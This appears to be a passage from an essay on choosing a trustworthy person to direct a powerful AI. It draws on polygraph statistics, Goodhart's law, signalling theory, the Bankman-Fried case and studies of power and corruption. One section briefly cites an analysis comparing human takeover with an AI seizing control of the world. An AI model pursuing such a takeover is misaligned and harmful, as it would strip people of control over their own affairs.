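Governments have a similar problem when they look for spies among their own staff. Some use the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. In the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumed the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was generous, because the median in 52 sets of laboratory data was 0.86 and the committee thought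 laboratory studies overestimate how well the test works in practice.

If the examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If they set it to fail only about 40 loyal employees, eight of the ten spies pass. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening staff. The US Department of Energy later cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

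In the search for an altruist, unlike the search for spies, the selectors want to appoint the rare person, so the more harmful error is reversed. If they wrongly reject an altruist, they lose one suitable person out of what may be millions. If they wrongly pass an egoist, the egoist may get the role. They should therefore make the test very strict. If the ten spies were ten altruists, the setting that finds eight of them would also pick out 1,598 other people, so each person picked would have a 0.5% chance of being an altruist. The stricter setting would find only two altruists, but it would raise that chance tenfold, to about 5%. Missing six more altruists hardly matters when there is only one post to fill.

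Strict tests would be more promising if selectors could combine several of them. But the National Research Council found no serious studies of combining the polygraph with other kinds of screening, and essentially no evidence on whether it adds anything to them. So nobody knew how often the tests were wrong about the same people, even though governments had good reason to find out. The Council's committee also worried that officials who trusted the polygraph would relax other precautions once an employee had passed. Selectors would run an even greater risk of this, because their test is meant to find someone they can stop checking.

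### The top score in a million

The strictest rule is to appoint whoever scores highest. If scores and altruism both follow a bell curve, the best guess about the winner's altruism is the validity times the score, with altruism and score both measured in standard deviations from the average. This is the same calculation as for the candidate who scored 130. The estimate is closer to the average than the score is, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

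The highest of a million draws from a bell curve is on average 4.86 standard deviations above the mean (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014, *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*). If a test of altruism has a validity of 0.3, the slightly generous figure used earlier, the top scorer's expected altruism is 0.3 × 4.86, or about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. On the scale used for IQ, that is a test score of 173 and an expected altruism of 122. About one person in 14 is that altruistic, so the selectors could have found someone similar in any large office. The top scorer has roughly a 4% chance of being among the most altruistic one in 1,000, over forty times the chance for someone picked at random, and a 6% chance of being less altruistic than average.

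A larger pool adds little. The top scorer among a billion people would have an expected altruism of 1.8. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts the highest of ten billion draws at about 6.45 standard deviations above the mean, so even a pool larger than the world's population would raise the figure to only 1.9. Raising the validity from 0.3 to 0.4 would also give about 1.9 with the original million people, and about 1.5 with only 10,000. Selectors would do better to study a few thousand people closely than to send a questionnaire to everyone on earth.

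They could also try to raise the validity by averaging several tests. Ten tests, each with a validity of 0.3, have a combined validity of about 0.71 if their scores correlate only because each test partly measures altruism. If the scores correlate with each other at 0.5, perhaps because they all reflect the candidate's reputation, the combined validity is 0.40, and adding more such tests could not raise it above 0.42.

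Even then, the winner is likely to disappoint. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even when the estimates are unbiased. The top-scoring candidate is usually both good and somewhat overrated. Selectors can correct their expectations by discounting every score, but if they know all the candidates equally well, the order stays the same and they appoint the same person. Discounting changes the result only when they know some candidates better than others. They should discount the score of a stranger with an impressive file more than that of someone whose colleagues have watched them for thirty years.

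Errors that all candidates share do less harm than errors that differ between them. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) notes that scoring everyone on the same items typically makes their errors positively correlated. A question that raises everyone's score equally does not affect who wins. Selectors should therefore give every candidate the same questions, but use several very different kinds of evidence for each.

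The winner will almost certainly not be the most altruistic person in the pool. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* reports that even when two measures correlate at 0.95, the person who ranks first out of a million on one hardly ever ranks first on the other. This need not be a problem, because the selectors are looking for someone good enough.

### Rare, enormous mistakes

So far the test's errors have followed a bell curve, which makes enormous errors almost impossible. Fewer than 1% of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean are more than five above it. The winner's very high score therefore most likely comes from a fair amount of altruism combined with a fair amount of luck.

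In a distribution with *heavy tails*, extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. If a test's errors are distributed this way, the most likely cause of a very high score may be one huge error. Suppose that the test works as before, except that one candidate in 10,000 gets an extremely high score for reasons unrelated to altruism, such as a journalist crediting them with somebody else's rescue. In a pool of a million, 100 people have such scores and take the top 100 places, so the winner's expected altruism is exactly average. Selectors who instead picked at random from the top 1% could expect altruism about 0.8 standard deviations above average, because only 100 of those 10,000 people would be there because of such an error.

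This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* calls the mildest version "regressional". Anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for the gap between the measure and what they want. This causes regression to the mean, which by itself only reduces the benefit of selection.

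In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when errors in a score make selection useless. They treat the score as the sum of the true value and an independent error, and calculate the expected true value as the required score rises without limit. If the errors have light enough tails and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value also rises without limit. If the errors have heavy tails and the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter, the expected true value falls back to the population average. Even then, moderate selection can help. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier essay on the same idea, includes an example in which the expected value rises and then falls as selection gets harsher.

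The safe amount of selection can be small. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied errors that follow a power law, under which doubling the size of an error makes it rarer only by a fixed factor, however large it already is. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further selection achieves nothing, from a strong form, in which it does harm. By their rough rule, if a measure correlates with the goal at 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. For one person in a million, the same rule implies a correlation within about a trillionth of 1. The rule is an approximation for very accurate measures and gives no sensible answer at a correlation of 0.3, but no test of altruism is nearly as accurate as the rule requires.

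A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected to the word "catastrophic" because an average result is no worse than not selecting at all. That result would still be bad for the selectors, because they would have given an ordinary person the role while believing they had found the best of a million.

The result can also be worse than average if the errors depend on the trait. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption of independence and built an example in which large errors tend to go with low true values. As the required score rises, the expected true value falls towards the lowest possible value. For selectors, this would mean that the candidate with the most impressive file was one of the least altruistic. This is only one example, but something similar could happen if people who care little for others work hardest on their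 reputations.

Selecting the top scorer can fail even without heavy tails if a test's errors depend on the trait it measures. A comment under the same essay describes a measure that is exactly right about unusual people and makes errors only about those within one standard deviation of the average. Those errors are unbiased and follow a bell curve, but they are large enough that, in a big pool, the highest scores all go to ordinary people. The top scorer could therefore be an ordinary person even if the test scored every great altruist correctly.

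Nobody seems to have measured whether errors in judging altruism have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two AI models that score chatbots' answers, and the scores seemed to have light tails, but this is weak evidence about referees and biographers. The tails probably depend on the kind of evidence. A maximum score on a questionnaire limits how large an error can be, but a record of money given away can produce enormous errors because some people are a million times richer than others. Selectors who ranked candidates by the total given would mostly find billionaires. Harsh selection works well if altruism itself has a heavier tail than the errors, so that a few people are vastly more altruistic than everyone else. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes this as the benign case.

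Selectors who do not know which case they are in can still reduce the danger by getting fresh evidence. In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated groups of 50 firms, each equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. A firm's performance was its skill plus luck, and each round, new firms replaced the worst 10%. When each firm kept the same heavy-tailed luck for life, the share of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back to about half, and firms that had lasted 100 rounds were less likely to be skilled than firms that had lasted 20. When every firm drew new luck each round, the share kept rising. A candidate's reputation is more like lifelong luck, since each new assessor has usually heard what the last one thought. Judgments from assessors who had never heard of the candidate and looked at different parts of the candidate's life would be closer to new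 draws.

Selectors could also cap scores, treating everyone in the top 1% as equal and drawing lots among them. If the test had no enormous errors, they would lose almost half of the possible gain, because the appointee's expected altruism would be 0.8 instead of 1.5.

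## What happens when candidates gain by seeming altruistic?

Drawing lots among the top scorers protects selectors against freak errors, but less against errors that candidates cause on purpose. Once people know the role will go to an altruist, everyone who wants it has a reason to seem altruistic.

Plato described the problem in *The Republic* about 2,400 years ago. In Book II, Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. Gyges seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon argues that a just man with such a ring would do much the same, because people are just only when they cannot get away with injustice. If a man never used the ring, others would praise him in public but privately think him a fool.

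Glaucon then imagines two men. One is completely unjust but hides it so well that everyone thinks he is a model of justice. The other is completely just, but everyone thinks he is a villain, and he suffers whipping, the rack and finally execution without changing. Glaucon wants to know whether justice is worth having for its own sake. For selectors, this is the worst case, because reputation is no guide to character. They could be sure of justice only in the man with the terrible reputation, which would keep him off any shortlist.

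### What candidates claim about themselves

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send and nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much such talk can convey. Their best-known example can be adapted to a school. A headteacher knows how badly the building needs repairs, on a scale from 0 to 1. An official wants to set a budget that matches the need, but the headteacher wants one that is higher by a fixed amount, *b*. If *b* is 0.1, the headteacher can credibly report only whether the need is above or below 0.3. The official would not believe anything more precise, because the headteacher would always overstate the need. If *b* is 0.25 or more, the official learns nothing.

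Candidates are less believable than the headteacher, who doesn't want a sound building replaced. An impostor wants the highest possible rating, however selfish they are, so the selectors learn nothing when a candidate says "I care about strangers." A candidate who says "You should choose her instead" is more credible. An altruist wants the selectors to find the best person and so has a reason to step aside for someone better, while an impostor usually loses by doing so. The selectors would still have to check that the candidate isn't just recommending a friend.

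Personality questionnaires are a little more informative than unsupported claims of altruism, because candidates may not know which answers the selectors want, though job applicants can often guess. In studies, people asked to fake a good score can typically raise theirs by half a standard deviation or more. Real applicants seem to exaggerate less. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Scott Birkeland and colleagues found that applicants scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher than non-applicants on conscientiousness and emotional stability, which most employers want, but less than 0.2 higher on agreeableness, the broad trait closest to kindness. That smaller gap may not hold when candidates are being selected for altruism, because they would know that kindness was the trait to exaggerate.

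Some of the gap may be real, because job applicants may differ from other people. Joyce Hogan, Paul Barrett and Robert Hogan (2007) avoided this problem by studying 5,266 people who applied for a customer-service job, were turned down, and applied again six months later. These people had a good reason to improve their answers, yet only about 5% or fewer raised their scores on any scale. This is probably the best evidence that faking is rarer than people might fear. However, the applicants may have already exaggerated as much as they dared the first time, and nobody had told them which answers had hurt them.

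Even if few candidates exaggerate, those who do will be heavily overrepresented among the top scores. Suppose that one candidate in ten exaggerates enough to raise their score by one standard deviation, and that everyone's scores otherwise follow the same bell curve. About half of the candidates who reach a score that only 1% of honest candidates reach will be exaggerating. The share rises to more than four in five at a score that only one honest candidate in 30,000 reaches. Selectors who appoint the top scorer therefore have to account for exaggeration, while an employer who only rejects the bottom third of applicants can mostly ignore it.

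Some tests include a lie scale, made up of statements such as "I have never said anything unkind". Anyone who agrees with many of these is probably exaggerating, but might be unusually good, so rejecting high scorers could exclude the people the search is meant to find. Other tests make people choose between two equally flattering statements, for example "I finish what I start" and "I put strangers' needs before my own". This format seems to reduce exaggeration in ordinary hiring, but candidates for this role would know to choose the altruistic statement.

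### What candidates give up

If anyone can easily claim to be altruistic, selectors could look for a *costly signal*, an act that wouldn't be worthwhile for people without the trait. The economist Michael Spence analysed such signals in 1973, using the example of education. Suppose that employers would pay able workers 2 and other workers 1 if they could tell them apart, and that a year of education costs an able worker 0.5 and anyone else 1. If employers pay 2 to people with a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else, able workers get the education, because it costs them 0.75 and raises their wage by 1. It would cost the others 1.5, so they don't get it. Employers can then tell who is able, even if nobody learned anything from the education.

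The same reasoning applies to altruism. Suppose that being chosen is worth *V* to an impostor and *A* to an altruist, that each unit of sacrifice costs the impostor *k*ₛ and the altruist *k*ₐ, and that the selectors consider only people who have made a sacrifice of size *c*. The impostor stays out if *k*ₛ*c* > *V*. The altruist comes forward if *k*ₐ*c* < *A*. So the sacrifice separates them only if

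*V*/*k*ₛ < *c* < *A*/*k*ₐ.

An altruist loses less by giving money away than an egoist does, because the altruist values the good the money does. Suppose every dollar does $4 worth of good and the altruist gives others' welfare a weight *w* of 0.2. The altruist then gets 80 cents' worth of satisfaction from each dollar given, so the net loss per dollar, *k*ₐ, is 0.2. For a complete egoist, the net loss *k*ₛ is 1. If the role is worth $100 to the egoist and $60 to the altruist, only the altruist would accept it when the required gift is between $100 and $300.

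An impostor wants the role for what they can take, which doesn't depend on who the other candidates are. An altruist wants it for the good they could do beyond what the next candidate would do, so an altruist who thinks the runner-up would be just as good has an *A* near zero and won't sacrifice much to be chosen. Requiring a large sacrifice therefore favours altruists who are convinced that nobody else can be trusted, which is a worrying quality in someone whose judgment an AI would follow.

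A bigger difficulty is the size of *V*. Spence's workers stood to gain a raise, but the person chosen here gains control over what a very powerful AI pursues, and nobody can give up more than they have. A selfish candidate with $2 million and a good pension could give up both, donate a kidney, and still think the role was worth it. If *V* is greater than *k*ₛ times the largest sacrifice anyone can make, every possible sacrifice is worth making for a selfish candidate.

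Selectors could lower the expected reward by drawing lots among everyone who makes the sacrifice. If each of them has a chance *p* of being chosen, the condition becomes *pV*/*k*ₛ < *c* < *pA*/*k*ₐ. Both limits fall by the same proportion, so a sacrifice that people can make might now be large enough. If the role is worth 1,000 times as much to an impostor as everything they could give up, a chance below one in 1,000 should deter them. But the selectors would then need more than 1,000 genuine altruists willing to give up nearly everything for a small chance of being chosen, and an egoist who enjoys long odds might still enter.

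Even a sacrifice that kept out every egoist would not keep out fanatics. People have given their money, freedom and lives for religions, nations and revolutions, some of which were very bad for everybody else. Suppose a fanatic values the role at 200, because it would let them impose their cause on the world, and finds sacrifice as easy as the altruist does. The altruist will sacrifice up to 300, and the fanatic up to 1,000. If selectors worried about impostors raise the required sacrifice to 400, they will lose the altruist but not the fanatic.

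Who benefits from a candidate's sacrifices can help distinguish an altruist from a fanatic. A missionary may gladly sell his house to build a church but find it very hard to sell it to build a mosque. Helping people who are of no use to the cause is harder for a fanatic than for an altruist, so a long history of such help is some evidence against fanaticism. Once candidates know what they could gain by being chosen, though, a fanatic can help such people to improve his chances, and so advance his cause.

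### Conduct from before anyone knew

For this reason, selectors might count only what candidates did before they could have heard of the role. In the model, *V* was zero then, so kindness brought only the usual thanks and reputation. For example, a woman who nursed a difficult neighbour through a long illness in 1995 did not do it to be chosen to guide an AI.

Judging candidates by what they did before they knew about the role seems to be the best of the simple remedies, but they may have had other reasons to seem altruistic then. A good reputation has always helped people who want votes, donors or promotion, and someone who wants power in general may start building one at school. Candidates can also influence what selectors learn about the past by throwing away letters and reminding old friends of flattering stories. Records that other people made at the time, such as those of schools, courts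 and banks, are safer evidence than recollections. The remedy also becomes less useful over time, because if the selectors ever need a replacement, candidates who grew up knowing about the role will always have had a reason to behave well.

### Preferring people who don't want it

Plato suggested choosing reluctant rulers. In Book I of the *Republic*, Socrates argues that good people do not want to rule for money or honour, and agree to do it mainly because the alternative is being ruled by someone worse. He thinks that in a city of only good people, they would compete to avoid office. In Book VII, he adds that the best-governed city is the one whose rulers are least eager to rule, and that such rulers must have a better life than ruling, which for Plato was philosophy.

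Real reluctance is probably a good sign, since it suggests that the person doesn't much want what the role offers. But someone who does want the role can also refuse it at first. Shakespeare's Richard III appears before the citizens of London with a prayer book, between two clergymen, and refuses the crown until his own ally persuades him.

Selectors could make refusal risky by sometimes taking people at their word, but this would not distinguish impostors from altruists who also want the role. The chance of getting the role may differ between accepting at once and refusing at first, and anyone who wants the role picks whichever chance is higher. An impostor multiplies both chances by *V* and an altruist multiplies both by *A*, so they make the same choice however much *V* and *A* differ. Refusing separates people who want the role from people who don't want it at all. The second group includes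 the humble, but also people who are lazy, frightened or unconvinced that the role matters, and it leaves out every altruist who has thought about the stakes and decided that they ought to accept.

Plato also relied on making office unattractive. His rulers own no private property beyond necessities and live together like soldiers in a camp. This lowers *V* for anyone who wants to be rich, but not for someone who wants to be obeyed.

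### Testing people who don't know it

Selectors could also secretly watch how candidates act when they believe no one is watching. Alain Cohn and colleagues (2019) tested people this way with small sums. Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at hotels, banks and other public places in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner about 40% of the time when the wallet held no money and 51% when it held about $13. In three countries where the researchers also tried about $94, the rate was 72%. Neither economists nor the public had predicted that people would be more honest when the wallet held more money.

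It would be rash to extend that trend to the control of an AI, and a committee cannot easily test candidates with a billion dollars. Small temptations stop working once a candidate has even a slight suspicion of being tested. Suppose an impostor could steal $10,000 but thinks there is a probability *s* that the opportunity is a test that decides who gets the role. If the role is worth *V* to them, they will leave the money alone when *sV* is greater than $10,000. If *V* is $1 billion, any suspicion above one in 100,000 is enough. So besides hiding the date of the test, the selectors would need a candidate who has no idea that anyone might be choosing a person for such a role, but the proposals have been public since 2012. Good behavior by someone who has read them is weaker evidence than the same behavior by someone who has never heard of them.

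Secret testing also requires selectors to deceive and spy on people without their consent. If selectors had no qualms about this, that would be a reason to doubt their judgment of character.

### Who comes forward

The candidate pool may also be worse than the population, because people who would misuse the role may be more likely to want it. If half of the 10,000 impostors in the earlier example apply, but only one in 20 of the 1,000 altruists does, selectors will see 5,000 impostors and 50 altruists, a ratio of 100 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. Inviting nominations instead of applications would help, as long as impostors couldn't arrange their own nominations.

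The economists Caselli and Morelli (2004) study the same problem in politics. In *Bad politicians*, they give two reasons why worse people have an advantage in seeking office. Incompetent people give up less by taking office because they would earn less elsewhere, and dishonest people gain more because they can use the office to enrich themselves. Even voters who choose well may then have few good candidates. Bad politicians can also make office less rewarding for good ones, so the pool of candidates may stay bad. An altruist might likewise hesitate to enter a contest that everyone assumed was full of frauds.

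None of this is inevitable. Besley (2005), in *Political Selection*, accepts that chance and personality affect who rises to the top, but argues that institutions have a more systematic influence. The choice of leader seems to matter most when institutions do little to constrain the leader afterwards. Braendle and Stutzer (2017) cite evidence that individual leaders affect economic growth in autocracies. The person whose idealized judgment an AI followed would be closer to an autocrat than to a prime minister who has a cabinet and faces elections.

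The best evidence that selection can go well comes from Sweden. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues (2017) compared the country's municipal politicians and members of parliament with the whole population. For the men, the data included tests of intelligence and leadership that the army gave to conscripts at about 18, long before most of them ran for office. On average, the politicians were significantly smarter and better leaders than the people they represented, even after accounting for family background. They also came from rich and poor families in roughly the same proportions as everyone else.

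So the candidates don't have to be worse than the population they come from, and a test they took before they were competing for the position can be informative decades later. But the army's test measured competence, so the Swedish scores don't show whether the politicians cared more about others than their neighbours did. Caselli and Morelli's dishonest candidates may be very competent. Swedish politicians also face parties, journalists and voters who can remove them, and their pay is unlikely to attract someone who wants to be a tyrant.

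At the other extreme are people who take power without being chosen. Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025) compares a person who uses AI to seize control of the world with an AI that does so itself. Davidson points out that people vary enormously in how moral they are, and that those willing to seize power are more likely than average to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Some might also be sadistic or vengeful. He leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse.

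Davidson also gives reasons to doubt that the selection is so simple. Whether someone seizes power depends less on how good their ultimate goals are than on whether they respect laws, property and other people's freedom. Anyone who judges actions only by their results, including a sincere altruist, has a reason to want control. A ruthless person may also behave better once they rule a rich world, because much of their bad behaviour was a way to get ahead.

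Someone who accepts an invitation from a legitimate body hasn't shown the same contempt for rules as someone who stages a coup, so Davidson's argument applies only partly to the selectors' candidates, though it applies fully to any who would cheat to be chosen. It also suggests that selectors should ask about more than altruism, because a candidate who would lie to them for the good of the world resembles a coup leader in the respect that Davidson thinks matters most.

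### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried became a billionaire in his twenties and was for a few years probably the world's best-known young altruist. He belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and then do it, and he said he was making money to give nearly all of it away. He founded a hedge fund, Alameda Research, in 2017 and a cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, in 2019, and both collapsed in November 2022.

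A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried the following year on all seven counts, including fraud and conspiracy, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction and the forfeiture on 12 June 2026. According to Courthouse News' *Second Circuit denies Sam Bankman-Fried’s bid to overturn FTX crypto fraud conviction*, the court called the evidence overwhelming and wrote that he had treated FTX "as his own personal piggy bank" while assuring customers that their money was safe. A judge has also refused him a new trial. In September 2026 he asked the US Supreme Court to review the conviction and the forfeiture (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*). Grigera Naón (2026) reported in June that he also had a pending application for a presidential pardon, and that the White House thought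 his chances slight.

He would have done well under several of the remedies above. He had planned to earn money and give it away since he was a student, years before he had any, so his early record would have counted in his favour. He also made large donations. But a donation is a costly signal only if the donor bears the cost. Prosecutors showed the jury that he had spent billions of dollars of customers' money on things including property, political donations, celebrity endorsements and publicity deals. When someone else is paying, *k*ₛ is close to zero, and an impostor can make any sacrifice the selectors ask for.

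Sam Bankman-Fried's admirers could not have seen the transfers. Investment Executive's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* reports the court's finding that he falsified business records to conceal transactions. Professional investors, who had far more access than his admirers, also put money into FTX.

Other facts were public, including that Bankman-Fried had founded both FTX and Alameda and that Alameda traded on FTX. *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, ABI's summary of the case, notes that he had a great deal of control over both companies and that Alameda became FTX's largest customer. That arrangement gave him an obvious opportunity to misuse customers' money, though it didn't show that he had done so. *Time* reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned some leaders of the effective altruism movement about his honesty and management as early as 2018.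 Those leaders had evidence that the public lacked. It came from people who had worked closely with him, but they had also fallen out with him, so the leaders could easily have dismissed the warnings as part of a business quarrel.

Sam Bankman-Fried was public about his attitude to risk. In a 2022 podcast, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said he would play, with some caveats, and would keep playing. Anyone who keeps playing will almost certainly destroy the world. A selector who heard his answer should have ruled him out, even if they were certain he was altruistic.

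It is harder to say whether he was an impostor. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified that he considered himself a utilitarian and did not think rules against lying and stealing fit into that view. If she is right, he could have been a sincere altruist who stole because he expected to do more good with the money than its owners would. But soon after the collapse he told the journalist Kelsey Piper, in messages she published, that his talk about ethics had been mostly a front. He later said he meant the way companies polish their image.

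The courts did not need to decide between these explanations. Bankman-Fried argued that his investments were sound and that customers would have got their money back. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) recounts the appeals court's reply that he had defrauded them as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, even if he firmly believed he could return it. Investigators had his messages, his accounts and the testimony of his closest colleagues, far more than selectors could expect to have about any candidate. This evidence proved what he had done with the money, but people who have read it still disagree about whether he cared about the strangers he said he was earning it for.

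## Does power change the motives of the person who holds it?

Bankman-Fried may have faked his altruism from the start, or he may have been sincere until he controlled billions of dollars of other people's money. The historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely, so he would probably have favored the second explanation.

People who quote Acton on power can mean three things: that power attracts selfish people, that it makes kind people less kind, or that it reveals selfishness people already had, because they no longer need anyone's approval and can stop pretending. Most stories of corruption fit all three. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* describes a German study that compared 76 inmates convicted of high-level white-collar crimes with 150 managers outside prison. The inmates were more narcissistic, but they may have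 been that way since school or become so after years of deference.

The earlier condition for a kind act, *wb* + *r* > *c*, helps to distinguish power changing a person's motives from power revealing them. Suppose a person gives others a weight (*w*) of 0.3, and an act costs them 10 (*c*), does 20 of good (*b*) and earns them 6 in credit (*r*). The act is worth 0.3 × 20 + 6 = 12 to them, so they do it. Once they are too powerful to need the credit, the act is worth only 6, so they don't do it, and they seem to have changed even though their *w* is still 0.3.

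If power only removes *r* or offers bigger temptations, selectors who knew a candidate's *w* could predict how the candidate would use power. If power lowers *w* itself, even a perfect test's result would be out of date after the appointment.

### Two theories

The psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed the approach theory of power in 2003. It starts from two tendencies that everyone has, to approach things that look rewarding and to hold back and watch for threats. Powerful people mostly approach, because they have more money, comfort and praise within reach and fewer people can punish them. People without power mostly hold back, as when a junior employee at a meeting checks everyone's face before speaking, while the boss interrupts. Keltner and his colleagues predicted that power would make socially inappropriate behaviour more likely, and that its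 effects would depend on how secure the power was, whether its holder was accountable to anyone, and the holder's personality.

Some psychologists think that power mainly frees people to act on the goals they already have, rather than giving them new ones. For example, someone who has always wanted to help strangers, but was afraid of looking foolish, might start helping them after gaining power. In *Interpersonal Power*, a review of the field, Sturm and Antonakis (2014) note that power usually brings a sense of entitlement but does not always have bad consequences.

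Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025), in *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, pooled 1,712 results from 813 samples, covering about 270,000 people. They found good support for the approach theory, and power seemed to influence behaviour mostly through people's feelings. According to *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), a summary from the lead researcher's university, power amplifies whatever traits leaders already have.

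If so, selectors could pick a kind person and expect power to make them kinder. But many of the pooled results are associations, and bold, cheerful people may be more likely to get promoted. Approach behaviour includes speaking first and taking risks as well as taking the money, so support for the theory is not evidence that power makes people selfish.

### Giving people power at random

By assigning power at random, an experimenter can rule out the possibility that selfish people sought it. David Kipnis did this in 1972 with 28 students, each of whom managed four workers in what seemed to be a small business. Half of the managers could raise or cut the workers' pay, transfer them or fire them. The others could only try to persuade them. The workers did not exist, and every manager saw the same output.

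The managers with more power tried to influence the workers more often and thought less of their work. They tended to attribute the workers' effort to their own control, and were less interested in meeting them. Thinking less of people is a plausible first step towards caring less about them, so this is some evidence that power can change *w*. But part of the effect may be a reasonable inference, because a manager who has offered pay rises all afternoon can't know whether the workers would have tried as hard without them. Nobody seems to have closely repeated the experiment since.

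Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), in *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power*, found that the effect depends on the person. They compared people with a "communal" orientation, who respond to others' needs without keeping count, with people with an "exchange" orientation, who expect something in return. In one study, participants sat in a professor's office, in either the professor's chair or the visitor's, and divided a set of tasks between themselves and someone who had not yet arrived. In the professor's chair, communal people took on more of the work and exchange people left more of it for the other person. If power simply made people selfish, both groups should have left more work for the other person.

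DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, found something similar for moral identity, meaning how much being moral, with traits such as caring and fairness, matters to a person's sense of self. In a survey of working adults, feeling powerful went with more self-interested behaviour only among people with a weak moral identity. In an experiment, students wrote about a time when they had power or about an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool. More points meant a better chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody would win. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Those who had written about power took about 7.5 if their moral identity was weak and 5.5 if it was strong.

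On this evidence, selectors should look for a strong moral identity, but researchers measure it with self-reports, which candidates could easily fake. The students had no actual power over anyone, and the difference was a couple of points in a lottery.

In the first study of *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) chose 162 Swiss business students at random as leaders. Each leader decided once how to divide real money with followers who were in the same room but did not know who their leader was. One option gave the leader 50 points more than the default and cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some also had an extra option that gave the leader 150 more and cost the followers 180.

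Leaders with one follower and no extra option had a 39% chance of making a harmful choice. Adding either more followers or the extra option raised this to about 60%, and adding both raised it to 78%.

The second study followed 168 leaders over 15 rounds. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all the participants what a responsible leader would do. Only about 3% endorsed the harmful option, and everyone heard the result. Then 72 of the leaders gained two more followers after the fifth round and access to the very harmful option after the tenth. Among leaders who had not endorsed the harmful option, 47% of those whose power stayed the same avoided harmful choices throughout the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those whose power grew.

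Bendahan and colleagues had also measured the leaders' honesty with a questionnaire weeks earlier. Honest leaders made fewer harmful choices at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty slowed the increase in harmful choices as power grew. They concluded that honesty did not protect leaders from corruption, which is a little too strong, because with only 72 leaders gaining power they could easily have missed some protection. Honest leaders may also have ended up behaving better than dishonest ones, since they started out better. Still, the study offers little reassurance to a selector who relies on a good honesty score.

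The increase was larger among leaders with high testosterone. Mead and colleagues (2018) later linked the same combination of power and testosterone to the exploitative, entitled side of narcissism. Both findings need more testing before anyone uses testosterone levels to screen candidates.

These leaders behaved worse when they had more power, but they may have cared about their followers just as much. The harmful options always gave the leader five points for every six that the followers lost. A leader who only weighed gains against losses would therefore choose both harmful options or neither, depending on whether their *w* was below 5/6. But most people also feel some guilt, which may not grow in proportion to the harm. Suppose a leader has a *w* of 0.5 and would give up 40 points to avoid feeling guilty. The smaller harmful option is worth 50 − 30 = 20 to this leader, so they refuse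 it. The larger one is worth 150 − 90 = 60, so they take it, even though their *w* has not changed.

The timing fits this explanation. Among leaders whose power grew, the predicted chance of choosing harmfully in all five rounds of a stage was 20% at first, 25% after they gained followers, and 39% after they gained the very harmful option, so most of the increase came with the larger prize. The researchers also point out that with three followers, the smaller harmful option took 20 points from each follower instead of 60, so leaders may have felt they weren't hurting anyone much.

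Selectors should worry about both a larger temptation and a smaller *w*, because either can affect what the AI does. A designer may be able to reduce the temptation by making the prize smaller, but a person whose concern for others shrinks under power should not have the role at all.

The experiments were also short. Foulk's *Being the boss is not always good* describes a longer one, which followed 108 managers over ten working days. Its findings suggest that feeling powerful made managers treat their colleagues worse, even though they were already managers. No experiment like this has lasted ten years, and an effect that builds up slowly could be much larger than any these experiments found.

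### Problems with replication

Most experiments on power use *priming*, which means getting people to think about power instead of giving them any. Participants might recall a time when they had power or read words such as "authority". Priming is cheap, and ethics committees like it, but several well-known findings have not held up.

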